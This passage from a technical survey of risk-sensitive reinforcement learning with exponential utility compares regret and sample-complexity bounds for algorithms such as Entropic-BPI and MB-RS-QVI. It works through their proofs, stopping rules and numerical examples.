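exp(βV) = exp(βV_ref) + [exp(βV) − exp(βV_ref)].

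The reference value V_ref is an optimistic estimate that the agent freezes once it has visited a state often enough. The first part then stops changing, so the agent can average it over all past visits. The second part changes as V improves, so the agent averages it over recent visits only. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because that part is small and varies little. The bonus depends on the observed variances of both parts.

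In the worst case, the regret is at most of order (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H) × H²√(SAK). This bound is smaller than RSQ2's by a factor of √H and RSVI2's by a factor of √S, but it holds only when the number of episodes is very large. For β ≥ 1, the agent has to visit a state more than exp(6βH) times before it freezes the final reference value. For β = 1 and H = 10, that is over 10^26 visits.

Hu and Leung also prove a second bound that depends on the problem, and the agent gets the smaller of the two without knowing which applies. When SA is at least H, the second bound is of order

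(1/|β|) × max over h of (Λ_{h−1} c_{h+1}) × H√(SAK).

Here c_{h+1} is the square root of the largest relative variance of exp(βV*) in any transition at step h. If transitions have little effect on what the agent can still earn, c_{h+1} is small and adds little to the regret. Hu and Leung show with a matching lower bound that the dependence on c_{h+1} is unavoidable in the worst case.

The other quantity, Λ_{h−1}, measures how much errors grow as they propagate back from step h to the first step. It is the product, over the steps before h, of the largest possible ratio exp(βV(s′))/E[exp(βV)] at each step. Each maximum is over all states, actions and policies, so the ratios no longer cancel along a trajectory, and the product can exceed exp(|β|H). In that case only the first bound is useful. Their paper leaves open whether the regret must depend on Λ.

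For some problems, the second bound is of order (exp(|β|(H−1)/2) − 1)/|β| × √(SAT), which has half the exponent of the earlier bounds. Hu and Leung say this matches the general lower bound within "a rich class of MDPs". The class contains problems where every ratio is at most exp(|β|/2)/√H. Since the largest ratio is never below 1, |β| must be at least log H, which is about 2.3 for H = 10. The condition holds if every possible transition has probability at least √H exp(−|β|/2), or 26% for |β| = 5 and H = 10. In that example |β|H = 50, so the agent's objective already depends almost entirely on the most extreme outcomes.

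The condition also rules out the problems that make exponential utility hard to learn. For example, a jackpot of H with probability exp(−βH) has a ratio of about exp(βH)/2, far above the limit. The match therefore shows that regret on these easier problems is no larger than the regret that the hardest problems force on every algorithm, but it leaves the hard problems unsolved.

### Comparing the bounds

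Some papers state regret in terms of the number of episodes K and others in terms of the number of steps T = KH, so the same bound can appear with or without a factor of √H. The table uses K and omits constants and logarithms. F stands for (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H), which approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

| Algorithm | Year | Regret after K episodes | Source of optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSVI | 2020 | (exp(3\|β\|H²) − 1)/(\|β\|H²) × H²S√(AK) | Bonus on Z with the same multiplier at every step |
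| RSQ | 2020 | (exp(3\|β\|H²) − 1)/(\|β\|H²) × H²√(HSAK) | The same, with updates after every step |
| RSVI2 | 2021 | F × H²S√(AK) | Doubly decaying bonus |
| RSQ2 | 2021 | F × H²√(HSAK), with the missing sum restored | Doubly decaying bonus |
| RODI, ROVI | 2022 | F × H²S√(AK) | Probability moved from bad outcomes to good ones |
| Risk-sensitive UCB-Advantage | 2023 | F × H²√(SAK), or less in some problems | Frozen reference values and observed variances |

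Every worst-case upper bound on regret since 2021 grows as exp(|β|H), while the 2020 lower bound grows as exp(|β|(H−1)/2). Liang and Luo report errors in the proof of that lower bound and prove one for positive β that grows only as exp(βH/6). With either lower bound, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is exponential.

One cause of the gap is that a bonus based on range shrinks too slowly. For example, an agent with β = 1 may play the earlier slot machine that never pays, knowing that the prize could be 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a range-based bonus after N plays is 22,025/√N. After the 65,000 or so plays needed to rule out the jackpot machine, the bonus is still 86, and the agent values the machine that never pays at 4.5. This value falls below 0.3 only after about 4 billion plays.

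The conversion from Z to V adds to the problem. The proofs for positive β allow a trajectory to collect the full reward at every step, which maximizes its errors, and allow Z to be 1 at the start, which maximizes V's sensitivity to those errors. These two worst cases can't occur together, because Z would be far above 1 if full rewards were common. Similarly, the largest variance and the smallest mean can't occur together when estimating a single exponential average.

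### From low regret to one good policy

A low total regret means that most of the policies an agent has played are good, but it doesn't identify a particular one. The simplest way to obtain a single policy is the step already used to derive the 2026 lower bound on regret, picking one of the K past policies at random. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it is more than ε from the optimum is at most

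Regret(K)/(Kε).

Write the regret bound as C√K. To bring this chance down to δ, the agent needs

K = C²/(ε²δ²).

Squaring C doubles the exponent. With the worst-case bound of Hu and Leung, the number of episodes is about

K = H²SA(exp(|β|H) − 1)²/(β²ε²δ²),

which grows as exp(2|β|H). Essakine and Vernade describe this as the best guarantee for agents that play whole episodes before their own work, which reduced the exponent to |β|H.

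The dependence on δ is also poor. The lower bounds grow only with log(1/δ), which rises from 3 to 6.9 as δ falls from 0.05 to 0.001, while 1/δ² rises from 400 to a million. The dependence is poor because Markov's inequality uses only the average loss. The same total regret could come from small losses in every episode or large losses in a few, and a randomly chosen episode might be one of those few.

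The agent can reach a small δ with fewer episodes by drawing several past policies at random and testing each on fresh episodes. If at least half of the past policies are good, ten draws will include a good one with probability above 99.9%. But to test a policy, the agent must accurately estimate the average of the exponentiated return, and the number of episodes needed to find good candidates still grows as exp(2|β|H).

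Both methods also fix the number of episodes in advance, using a bound for the worst possible problem. They have no way to detect that the agent has found a good policy early, so it keeps playing until it reaches that number.

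## When can the agent stop exploring and trust its policy?

An agent can stop early if it can use its own data to compute an upper bound on how far its current policy is from the best one. This bound is called a certificate. The agent recomputes the certificate before every episode, stops once it is small enough, and outputs the corresponding policy. The number of episodes therefore depends on the problem the agent faces.

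Essakine and Vernade presented the first algorithm of this kind for exponential utility, Entropic-BPI, at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. It reduces the exponential factor in the number of episodes from exp(2|β|H) to exp(|β|G_max). For positive β, however, the reduction can require an extremely small ε.

### The method for expected returns

Entropic-BPI adapts an algorithm for the expected return, BPI-UCBVI, from Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*. BPI-UCBVI plays the policy with the highest optimistic value, using bonuses that depend on the observed variance. It then computes a certificate G for that policy by working backwards from the last step:

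G_h = error from estimating the transitions at step h + (1 + 3/H) × average of G_{h+1} over the observed next states.

The agent stops when the certificate at the start state is at most ε. If ε ≤ 1/S², this takes about H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

Under exponential utility, the agent can bound errors in Z much more easily than errors in V, because the Bellman equation for Z is linear in the transition probabilities. But ε limits the error in V, so Entropic-BPI needs a bonus suited to Z and a stopping rule that converts the certificate back to V without loosening it by an exponential factor.

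### A bonus that can shrink as 1/N

After N visits to a state and action at some step, the agent has an estimate p̂ of the next-state probabilities p. With high probability, at every step, state and action,

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ α/N, where α = log(3SAH/δ) + S log(8e(N+1)).

Relative entropy measures error well when rare outcomes matter. Suppose a slot machine has paid nothing in a million plays, and α is 20. The relative-entropy inequality rules out any chance of winning above about 2 in 100,000, while Hoeffding's inequality with the same α only rules out chances above about 3 in 1,000. As the number of plays N grows without a win, the first limit shrinks as 1/N and Hoeffding's as 1/√N.

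Essakine and Vernade use the set of all p that satisfy this inequality to motivate the method, but the algorithm never searches through it. It uses a formula for the bonus instead. For positive β, this is

b = 2√2 × √(Var(Z_up) α*/N) + (5α + 4Hα*) × w/N, with w = exp(β(H−h)).

Var(Z_up) is the variance, over the observed next states, of an optimistic estimate of Z. The range w is the largest value Z can have after step h if every remaining reward is 1. The second width, α* = log(3SAH/δ) + log(8e(N+1)), has no factor S outside the logarithms because it only has to cover the error in one average, that of the optimal Z.

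The doubly decaying bonus of the earlier regret algorithms was proportional to w/√N. In the new bonus, only the variance term shrinks as 1/√N; the range term shrinks faster, as 1/N. On the slot machine that never pays, an agent with β = 1 and a possible prize of 10 needed about 4 billion plays with the old bonus to value the machine below 0.3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bonus needs only 65,000, which is about as few as any algorithm would need to rule out the jackpot. The observed variance is zero, so the bonus is 22,025/N. After 65,000 plays it is 0.34, and the agent values the machine at log 1.34 ≈ 0.29.

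### Optimistic and pessimistic values

The agent computes an upper estimate Z_up and a lower estimate Z_low of the optimal exponential value, working backwards from Z_up = Z_low = 1 after the last step. For positive β, the updates for a state and action with reward r are

Z_up = exp(βr) × [average of Z_up(s′) + b + (1/H) × average of (Z_up(s′) − Z_low(s′))],

Z_low = exp(βr) × [average of Z_low(s′) − b − (1/H) × average of (Z_up(s′) − Z_low(s′))].

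The averages are over the observed next states s′. The bonus should use the variance of the true optimal Z, but the agent doesn't know Z, so it uses Z_up instead. The last term uses the gap between the two estimates to cover the resulting error. The factor 1/H keeps these corrections small enough that, over H steps, they multiply the result by at most a constant.

The agent also keeps both estimates between 1 and exp(β(H−h+1)), the smallest and largest values that Z can have at step h. The paper gives the upper limit as exp(β(H−h−1)), which must be a misprint, because the true Z exceeds that limit whenever the agent can earn a reward of 1 at every remaining step.

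In each state, an agent with positive β takes the action with the highest Z_up. For negative β, a low Z means a high value, so Z_low is the optimistic estimate and the agent takes the action with the lowest Z_low. The bonus then uses the variance of Z_low, and w becomes 1 − exp(−|β|(H−h)), which is never above 1.

### The certificate and the stopping rule

For the greedy policy π, the certificate satisfies

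G_h = exp(βr) × [3b + (1 + 3/H) × average of G_{h+1}(s′)], with G_{H+1} = 0.

The three bonuses cover the gap between the agent's estimate and the policy's true value, which comes from optimism in the estimate and sampling errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, two bounds hold in every episode. For positive β, the optimal value Z* at the start is at most Z_up, and the policy's value Z^π is at least Z_up − G. For negative β, Z* is at least Z_low, and Z^π is at most Z_low + G.

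To decide when to stop, the agent has to turn G into an error in V. By definition,

V* − V^π = (1/β) log(Z*/Z^π).

Take positive β first. Since Z* − Z^π ≤ G,

V* − V^π ≤ (1/β) log(1 + G/Z^π).

This is at most ε if G ≤ (exp(βε) − 1)Z^π. The agent doesn't know Z^π, but it knows that Z^π is at least Z_up − G. It can therefore require G ≤ (exp(βε) − 1)(Z_up − G), which rearranges to

G ≤ (1 − exp(−βε)) × Z_up.

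For negative β, Z^π is larger than Z*, and the same formula gives

V* − V^π = −(1/|β|) log(1 − (Z^π − Z*)/Z^π).

This is at most ε if G ≤ (1 − exp(−|β|ε))Z^π. The agent replaces the unknown Z^π by Z_low, which is smaller, and stops when

G ≤ (1 − exp(−|β|ε)) × Z_low.

For both signs of β, the agent compares the certificate with a fixed fraction of the optimistic exponential value. With |β| = 1 and ε = 0.1, this fraction is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The rule is slightly stricter than necessary for negative β. Because Z^π ≤ Z_low + G, the ratio Z^π/Z* is at most 1 + G/Z_low, so the agent could safely stop once G/Z_low falls to exp(0.1) − 1, or about 10.5%.

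The agent can compute G, Z_up and Z_low in one backward pass, which takes about as much work as ordinary planning. It doesn't need to know G_max, and the argument for the stopping rule holds for any ε. Only the bound on how long the agent takes to stop requires ε to be small.

### Why the error is relative to Z

A simpler rule would follow the earlier regret proofs, which use only the fact that Z ≥ 1 when β > 0, and stop exploration when G ≤ βε. This rule is correct, but it can make the agent explore far longer than necessary.

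The earlier gamble, which pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, has an exponential value Z of about 11,000 for an agent with β = 1. With ε = 0.1, the simple rule would require G to be at most 0.1, while the relative rule allows G to be as large as about 1,000. An error of 1,000 is about 10% of Z, so it changes V by about 0.1. Estimating Z to within 1,000 takes about 100 episodes, whereas estimating it to within 0.1 would take about 12 billion.

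The relative rule helps much less with the jackpot that has a 4.5 in 100,000 chance. There Z is only 2, so the permitted error rises from 0.1 to about 0.2, and the number of episodes falls from about 2.2 million to 550,000. This jackpot is now the hardest case, so the worst-case number of episodes falls from 12 billion to 550,000, which removes the extra factor of exp(βG_max) in the older bounds.

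For negative β, Z is at most 1 and can be as small as exp(−|β|H). A single error threshold for every problem would have to work for this smallest value, so it would be about |β|ε exp(−|β|H). The relative rule instead uses the agent's estimate of Z, which may be far larger.

### How many episodes the algorithm needs

Write x = |β|G_max. The main theorem of Essakine and Vernade states that, for small enough ε, with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm outputs an ε-optimal policy after at most

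τ ≤ C × SAH × 4 sinh²(x/2)/(1 − exp(−|β|ε))² × log(3SAH/δ)

episodes. The factor C contains a constant and further logarithms. If x is large and |β|ε is small, the bound is about

C × SAH × exp(|β|G_max) log(3SAH/δ)/(βε)².

As β approaches 0, it becomes proportional to SAH × G_max²/ε², which is at most SAH³/ε², the rate of BPI-UCBVI.

For positive β, the proof uses the fact that in every episode before the stopping rule fires, the ratio G/Z_up is above 1 − exp(−βε), which is roughly βε when βε is small. The sum of these ratios over τ such episodes therefore grows at least linearly in τ. If the sum can also be shown to grow no faster than √τ, then τ is bounded.

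To bound the ratio in one episode, the proof replaces the estimated transition probabilities by the true ones and expands the recursion for G. The result is a sum over the steps of the episode. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range term of the bonus, step h contributes

exp(β × rewards up to step h) × √(Var(Z_{h+1}))/Z_1 × 1/√N_h.

Here Var(Z_{h+1}) is the variance of the policy's exponential value over the next state, and N_h is the number of past visits to the state and action at step h.

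The proof then needs to add up the variances without assuming the worst at every step. Let σ_h(s) be the variance of exp(βR) when R is the return from state s at step h onwards. The law of total variance splits it into the part due to the next transition and the part due to everything after it:

σ_h(s) = exp(2βr) × (Var(Z_{h+1}(s′)) + E[σ_{h+1}(s′)]).

In the earlier two-day example with β = −1, suppose the worker travels on day one and tosses the coin if the site is poor. On arrival, Z is 0.007 at the rich site and 0.509 at the poor one. Uncertainty about which site it will be contributes 0.063 to the variance. The coin toss has a variance of 0.241 at the poor site, which the worker reaches half the time, so it adds 0.120. The total, 0.184, is the variance of exp(−R) for the whole plan. Dividing it by Z² = 0.258² gives a relative variance of 2.8.

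Expanding this recursion shows that the variance of exp(βR) equals the expected sum of the per-step variances, each multiplied by exp(2β × rewards so far). Dividing this expected sum by Z² gives the policy's relative variance, which is at most sinh²(x/2) by the Bhatia–Davis inequality. Bounding each step separately could add a factor of H.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from the visit counts. It limits a sum of products by the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other, which gives

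G/Z^π ≤ constant × √(relative variance) × √(E[sum over h of 1/N_h]).

The last factor shrinks as the agent collects data. The N-th visit to a state-action pair at a given step contributes 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N grows only as log N. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, so over τ episodes the visit terms add up to about SAH log τ. The proof has to use expected visit counts instead of actual ones, but the two differ by at most a constant factor once the counts are large enough.

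Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more, this time across episodes, gives

τ × βε ≤ constant × √(τ × relative variance × SAH),

again up to logarithms. Solving for τ gives SAH × relative variance/(βε)², which is the theorem. For a single policy, the sample average needs the same number of episodes without the factor SAH.

### Comparing the upper and lower bounds

The new upper bound has almost the same form as the lower bound for agents that play whole episodes.

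| Part of the bound | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | SAH | SAH |
| Largest return | 4 sinh²(x/2) | 4 sinh²(x/2) |
| Accuracy, β > 0 | 1/(exp(βε) − 1)² | exp(2βε)/(exp(βε) − 1)² |
| Accuracy, β < 0 | exp(−2\|β\|ε)/(exp(\|β\|ε) − 1)² | exp(2\|β\|ε)/(exp(\|β\|ε) − 1)² |
| Confidence | log(1/δ) | log(3SAH/δ) |
| Other factors | 1/1650 | C |

The accuracy terms are nearly equal. At |β|ε = 0.1, they differ by a factor of 1.2 for positive β and 1.5 for negative β, because the stopping rule uses estimates in place of the true Z^π. The confidence terms differ by log(3SAH).

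The factor C is another matter. In the full statement of the theorem it is the square of

2765 e²² × log(4e¹⁷(S+1)(H+1) exp(|β|H) SAH²/(exp(|β|ε) − 1)).

The number in front of the logarithm is about 10^13, so C is at least 10^26. With 10 states, 2 actions, H = 10, |β| = 1, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 10^33 times the lower one. The last steps of the proof give a smaller constant, 36²e²⁶, or about 2.5 × 10^14. Most of it comes from allowing errors to grow by a factor of 1 + 13/H at each step, which compounds to as much as e¹³ over H steps and is squared when solving for τ. BPI-UCBVI has a similar constant, 5904e²⁶. Constants this large make the theorem useless for predicting how long a run will take, but the algorithm uses only the much smaller constants in the bonus.

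C also depends on risk, because it contains the square of the logarithm of exp(|β|H), which is (|β|H)². The upper bound therefore grows as (|β|H)² exp(|β|G_max), while the lower bound has no such polynomial factor. When |β|H = 50, this widens the gap between the bounds by another factor of 2,500 or more.

"Tight" therefore means that the two bounds have the same exponential factor and the same dependence on S, A and ε, up to logarithms. The lower bound is for specially constructed problems. On an easier problem with the same G_max, the policies' relative variance may be far below sinh²(x/2), and the proof suggests that the agent will stop sooner. But there is no matching lower bound for each individual problem.

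### How small ε has to be

The theorem requires ε to be at most 2/(|β|HS), which is 0.02 when |β| = 1 and H = S = 10. Bahrami and colleagues' bound for a discounted problem with a simulator holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ).

The condition is there because of the range term in the bonus. It adds a second term to the bound on τ, and the theorem omits that term on the assumption that ε is small enough for the first one to dominate. Write L = log(3SAH/δ). For positive β, and up to a common logarithmic factor, the proof gives the two terms as

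SAH × 4 sinh²(x/2) × (L + 1)/(1 − exp(−βε))²

and

3SAH² × exp(βH) × (L + S)/(1 − exp(−βε)).

The second grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it contains exp(βH) instead of exp(βG_max). For large x and small βε, the first term is the larger one only if

ε ≤ (L + 1)/(3βH(L + S)) × exp(−β(H − G_max)).

If G_max is close to H, the last factor is about 1, so this condition is similar to the theorem's. If G_max is far below H, ε must be exponentially smaller. Changing the constants in the proof would move the threshold but not remove this exponential factor.

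The lower bound uses problems of this kind, since their G_max is at most 2H/3. In the small version with S = 10, A = 2, H = 30, G_max = 17 and β = 0.5, the theorem's condition allows ε up to 0.013, but the G_max term in the formula above is the larger one only when ε is below about 0.00002.

The range w is part of the algorithm, so this is a weakness of the algorithm as well as the proof. In the small version, w is about 2 million at the first step. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the range term in that step's bonus alone keeps the certificate above its threshold for about 500 billion episodes. The lower bound is only 27 million episodes.

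The earlier hundred-step game, which gives a reward only on its last step, is a more extreme case. Its G_max is 1, so an agent with β = 1 faces little risk. But w is exp(99) at the first step, and with ε = 0.1 the algorithm can't stop before it has played more than 10^48 episodes. Essakine and Vernade note that using H may overestimate the difficulty of problems with sparse rewards, and their theorem avoids this overestimate only in its first term. The agent doesn't need to know G_max, but it needs more episodes without it.

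An agent that knows the highest reward available at each step can partly fix the problem by replacing H − h in w with the sum of those rewards over the remaining steps. In the hundred-step game the sum is 1, and the problem disappears. In other tasks the sum can still be well above G_max, because the agent may be unable to collect all of those rewards in a single episode.

This difficulty does not arise for a risk-averse agent. When β is negative, w is at most 1, so the only exponential factor in the second term comes from dividing by Z^π. The published proof bounds 1/Z^π by exp(|β|H), but no return exceeds G_max, so 1/Z^π is at most exp(|β|G_max). With this bound, both terms contain the same exponential, and the first term dominates once ε is below roughly 1/(|β|HS), regardless of the gap between G_max and H.

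### Regret if the agent never stops

The same certificate also limits regret. If the agent ignores the stopping rule and keeps playing the greedy policy, the loss in each episode is at most G/(|β|Z^π), because log(1 + u) is at most u. Adding up these ratios as before, Essakine and Vernade show that the regret after K episodes is at most of order

(1/|β|) × √(4 sinh²(x/2) × SAHK) + (exp(|β|H)/|β|) × S²AH²,

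up to logarithms. They print the second term with H instead of H², but their proof appears to drop a factor of H that the proof for the stopping time keeps.

For large x, the first term grows as exp(|β|G_max/2)/|β| × √(SAHK), which matches their lower bound on regret up to constants and logarithms. When G_max is close to H, the exponent is half that of the earlier upper bounds. For |β| = 1 and H = 10, this reduces the exponential factor from about 22,000 to about 150.

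The second term doesn't grow with K except through logarithms, so it matters less and less over time. For positive β, the first term overtakes it after about

K = exp(β(2H − G_max)) × S³AH³

episodes. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, β = 1 and G_max = 10, that is about 44 billion. If G_max were 5 instead, it would be about 6.5 trillion. The leading term therefore describes the regret only in very long runs.

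### Experiments with eight states

Essakine and Vernade tested the algorithm on a small problem with eight states and two actions. Six of the states form a path to a goal, where the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. The safe action always moves the agent one state along the path. The risky action jumps ahead, but it can drop the agent into an absorbing state with no reward. A jump from the start fails 95% of the time and otherwise lands on the fifth state of the path. From there, a second jump fails 85% of the time and otherwise reaches the goal.

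They set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 and averaged the stopping time over 15 runs with different random seeds. One set of experiments fixed H at 7 and raised β from 2.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5. The other fixed β at 0.5 and raised H from 5 to 17 in steps of 2. In both, the number of episodes increased sharply, and its logarithm grew roughly linearly. The slope changed as β grew, and they suggest this was because the learned policy, and with it the relative variance, changed until β reached about 3.5.

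None of these runs satisfies the condition in the theorem. With eight states, the largest ε it allows is between 0.008 and 0.014 in the first set of experiments and between 0.03 and 0.1 in the second, so 0.2 is 2 to 25 times too large.

The growth with β also can't come from the term the theorem is about. Under any fixed policy in this problem, the best outcome has a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%. For positive β, the mean of exp(βR) is therefore at least 0.75% of its largest value, so the relative variance of exp(βR) is at most 1/0.0075 − 1 ≈ 132, however large β is. At fixed ε, the corresponding number of episodes is at most proportional to 132/(1 − exp(−βε))², which falls as β rises.

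The range term is a more likely cause. With H = 7, the best possible return is 5, so Z grows at most as exp(5β), while w at the first step grows as exp(6β). The experiments show that the algorithm becomes slower for more risk-seeking agents, but testing the factor exp(|β|G_max) would require problems in which the important outcomes become rarer as β increases, as they do in the lower bound.

The last experiment compared regret on the same problem for β = 1, 2, 3 and 4, over up to 10 million episodes. The version of Entropic-BPI that never stops had lower regret than RSVI, RSQ, RSVI2, RSQ2, ROVI, two versions of RODI and Hu and Leung's risk-sensitive UCB-Advantage algorithm. Its lead became more noticeable as β increased. This is consistent with the smaller exponent in its regret bound, but 10 million episodes are too few to judge every competitor. Even at β = 1 and H = 3, Hu and Leung's algorithm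 needs more than 66 million visits to a state before it freezes its final reference value.

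## How many samples are enough when a simulator can be queried anywhere?

An agent with a simulator does not need to explore. Mortensen and Talebi chose this setting for discounted problems with the recursive criterion because it separates the samples needed to handle the risk-sensitive objective from those needed to explore.

Lower bounds on the number of simulator calls also apply to agents that don't have a simulator. An agent with a simulator can play out an episode by requesting one next state after another, so it can learn from 10,000 calls whatever an exploring agent can learn from 1,000 episodes of 10 steps. If a problem takes exponentially many calls even with a simulator, an exploring agent also needs exponentially many steps, however well it explores.

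### Estimating a model and then solving it

The simplest approach is to estimate the transition probabilities and then plan as if the estimates were exact. For expected return, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang proved in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) that no algorithm needs substantially fewer samples in the worst case. Mortensen and Talebi adapted the approach to exponential utility in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025). Their algorithm, MB-RS-QVI (model-based risk-sensitive Q-value iteration), has four steps.

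1. Call the simulator N times for each state and action, which takes T = NSA calls in total.
2. Estimate each transition probability p̂(s′|s,a) as the share of the N calls that returned s′.
3. Start from Q = 0 and repeat the following update k times for every state and action:

   Q_new(s,a) = r + γ × (1/β) log Σ p̂(s′|s,a) exp(β max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)), where the sum is over s′.

4. Output the final values Q_k and the policy π_k that takes the action with the highest Q_k in each state.

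Only the first step uses new data. The update is a γ-contraction, so stopping after k rounds leaves an error of at most γ^k/(1−γ) relative to the exact solution of the estimated model. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring this bound below 0.1. More rounds can make the error arbitrarily small, but they can't correct errors in p̂.

Those errors can have a large effect. Suppose β = −1 and γ = 0.9, and an action gives no reward now but leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0. If all 100 calls to the simulator return the state worth 10, the algorithm estimates the action's value as 9. If one of them returns the state worth 0 instead, the estimate falls to 4.1. A risk-neutral algorithm's estimate would fall only from 9 to 8.9.

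MB-RS-QVI has no bonuses and no stopping rule, so the user must choose N in advance. How large N must be in theory depends on whether the goal is value learning, where every Q_k(s,a) must be within ε of its true value, or policy learning, where π_k must be within ε of optimal from every state.

### How two worst cases doubled the exponent

For value learning, let x = |β|/(1−γ) and Y = exp(βV*(s′)), where s′ is a random next state. For a given state and action, let h be the true average of Y and ĥ its average over the N samples. V* lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so when β is negative, Y lies between exp(−x) and 1. When β is positive, dividing Y by exp(x) puts it in the same range and leaves the ratio ĥ/h unchanged.

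Replacing h by ĥ changes Q by (γ/|β|) × |log(ĥ/h)| in a single update. Similar errors can occur at every later step, and discounting reduces each one by a further factor of γ. Adding them up gives

error in Q ≤ γ/((1−γ)|β|) × max |log(ĥ/h)|,

where the maximum is over all states and actions.

Mortensen and Talebi bounded the logarithm by |ĥ − h| divided by exp(−x), the smallest value that either average could have. This yields their sensitivity lemma:

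error in Q ≤ γ exp(x)/((1−γ)|β|) × max |ĥ − h|.

With |β| = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is about 198,000. The lemma guarantees an error in Q below 0.1 only if every ĥ is within 0.0000005 of h.

They then used Hoeffding's inequality to find how many samples give that accuracy. The number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so it contains the square of exp(x). Allowing half of ε for sampling errors and half for stopping after k rounds, the two results together show that

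T = 2SA × γ²(exp(x) − 1)²/(ε²(1−γ)²β²) × log(2SA/δ)

calls are enough for value learning.

This argument is from the May 2026 revision of their paper. The 2025 version had the same exponential factor, exp(2|β|/(1−γ)), but also an extra factor of about S, because it required the whole estimated distribution p̂ to be close to p. That takes more samples than estimating the average of one fixed function of s′.

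A more general proof had the same exponent. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, analysed the same kind of algorithm for a family of risk measures that includes the entropic value for risk-averse agents. Each measure is maximised over an auxiliary number, and the proof must cover a grid of its possible values. For the entropic value, the grid's size is proportional to exp(x), and its logarithm adds a factor of about x to the bound, which still grows as exp(2x).

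### A sharper proof for the same algorithm

In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues halved the exponent without changing the algorithm. They kept the true average h in the denominator and replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's. With L = log(2SA/δ), it gives

|ĥ − h|/h ≤ √(2Var(Y)L/N)/h + 2(1 − exp(−x))L/(3Nh).

By the Bhatia–Davis inequality, the ratio of Y's standard deviation to h is at most sinh(x/2), which grows only as exp(x/2). The number of samples needed depends on the square of this ratio, so it grows as exp(x).

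For x = 10, the older proof combined the largest variance with the smallest average, which overestimated the relative error by a factor of 148. The new proof removes the square of that factor, which is about 22,000, or exp(10).

The remaining steps turn the relative error into an error in log h and multiply it by γ/((1−γ)|β|). The resulting theorem states that value learning succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

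T ≥ 8SA × L × (exp(x) − 1) × max{ 1, 4γ²(1 − exp(−x))/(ε²(1−γ)²β²), 2γ/(3ε(1−γ)|β|) }.

The 1 in the maximum ensures that ĥ is within 50% of h, so that the logarithm is well behaved. The other two terms come from the variance and the range of Y. For small ε the variance term is the largest, and the bound is proportional to

SA × exp(|β|/(1−γ))/(ε²(1−γ)²β²),

up to logarithms. With |β| = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exponential factor falls from exp(20), about 485 million, to exp(10), about 22,000.

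The actual saving is smaller because the numerical constant rises from 2 to 32. For small ε, the new bound is lower by a factor of exp(x)/16, which is about 1,400 in this example. When x is below log 16 (about 2.8), the older bound is better. The table compares the bounds for value learning with S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9, |β| = 1, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Exponential factor | Simulator calls |
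|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 2025 version | exp(2x) | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Upper bound, May 2026 revision | exp(2x) | 2.6 × 10^16 |
| Upper bound, October 2026 | exp(x) | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| Lower bound for every algorithm | exp(x) | 400,000 |

The last two rows have the same exponential factor but differ by a factor of about 48 million. A factor of 100 comes from (1−γ)^−2, and the rest from constants and logarithms.

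The theorem of Bahrami and colleagues holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), but it requires far more samples than necessary when ε is large. At ε = 10, any guess between 0 and 10 is accurate enough in this example, so no data are necessary, yet the theorem requires 76 million calls. Some proofs for the expected return once had a related weakness, because they applied only when the number of samples exceeded SA/(1−γ)³ and so did not cover coarse solutions that use fewer samples. Gen Li and colleagues removed this restriction in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

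### From accurate values to a good policy

The bounds for learning a good policy are larger than the bounds for learning accurate values, because small errors in the values can lead the agent to choose a worse action again and again. Finding a good policy seems easier because the ranking of the actions is still correct when every estimate is too high by the same amount.

Suppose the estimated values are all within α of the optimal ones. When the agent compares two actions, the estimate for what follows one action may be too high by γα and the estimate for the other too low by γα. It can therefore lose up to 2γα by choosing the wrong one. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to

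2γα/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.9, this is 18α. To guarantee a policy within ε of optimal this way, the agent needs value estimates accurate to within ε/18, which takes 324 times as many samples as estimating them to within ε.

The other route bounds the error in the output policy's value directly. The algorithm uses the same data to choose π_k and to evaluate it, so it tends to choose a policy whose samples happened to be favourable, and a bound for a single fixed policy does not account for this. Bahrami and colleagues therefore require the estimated values of all policies to be accurate at once. There are A^S policies that use one fixed action in each state, and the required number of samples grows with the logarithm of that number, S log A. The example with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 such policies, and this route takes about five times as many simulator calls as value learning.

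Their theorem uses whichever route needs fewer samples. The resulting bound for learning a policy is larger than the bound for learning values by a factor of min{S, 1/(1−γ)²}, up to constants and logarithms. This factor may not be necessary. For the expected return, the best bounds for the two tasks grow at the same rate, and the same plug-in approach achieves that rate for policies.

### The remaining gap

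The upper bound for value learning and the lower bound for every algorithm have the same exponential factor and the same dependence on S, A, ε and β, up to logarithmic factors. They differ by a factor of (1−γ)^−2, which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. For policy learning, the gap has an additional factor of min{S, 1/(1−γ)²}.

The factor (1−γ)^−2 comes from assuming that the worst one-step error occurs at every step. In the problem used to prove the lower bound, only one transition is random, so a sampling error affects the value once. To close the gap between the bounds, someone would have to prove that the errors cannot all be as large as possible at the same time, or find a harder problem in which they can.

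The case of small β suggests that both bounds are loose. As β approaches zero, the upper bound for value learning becomes proportional to

SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁴),

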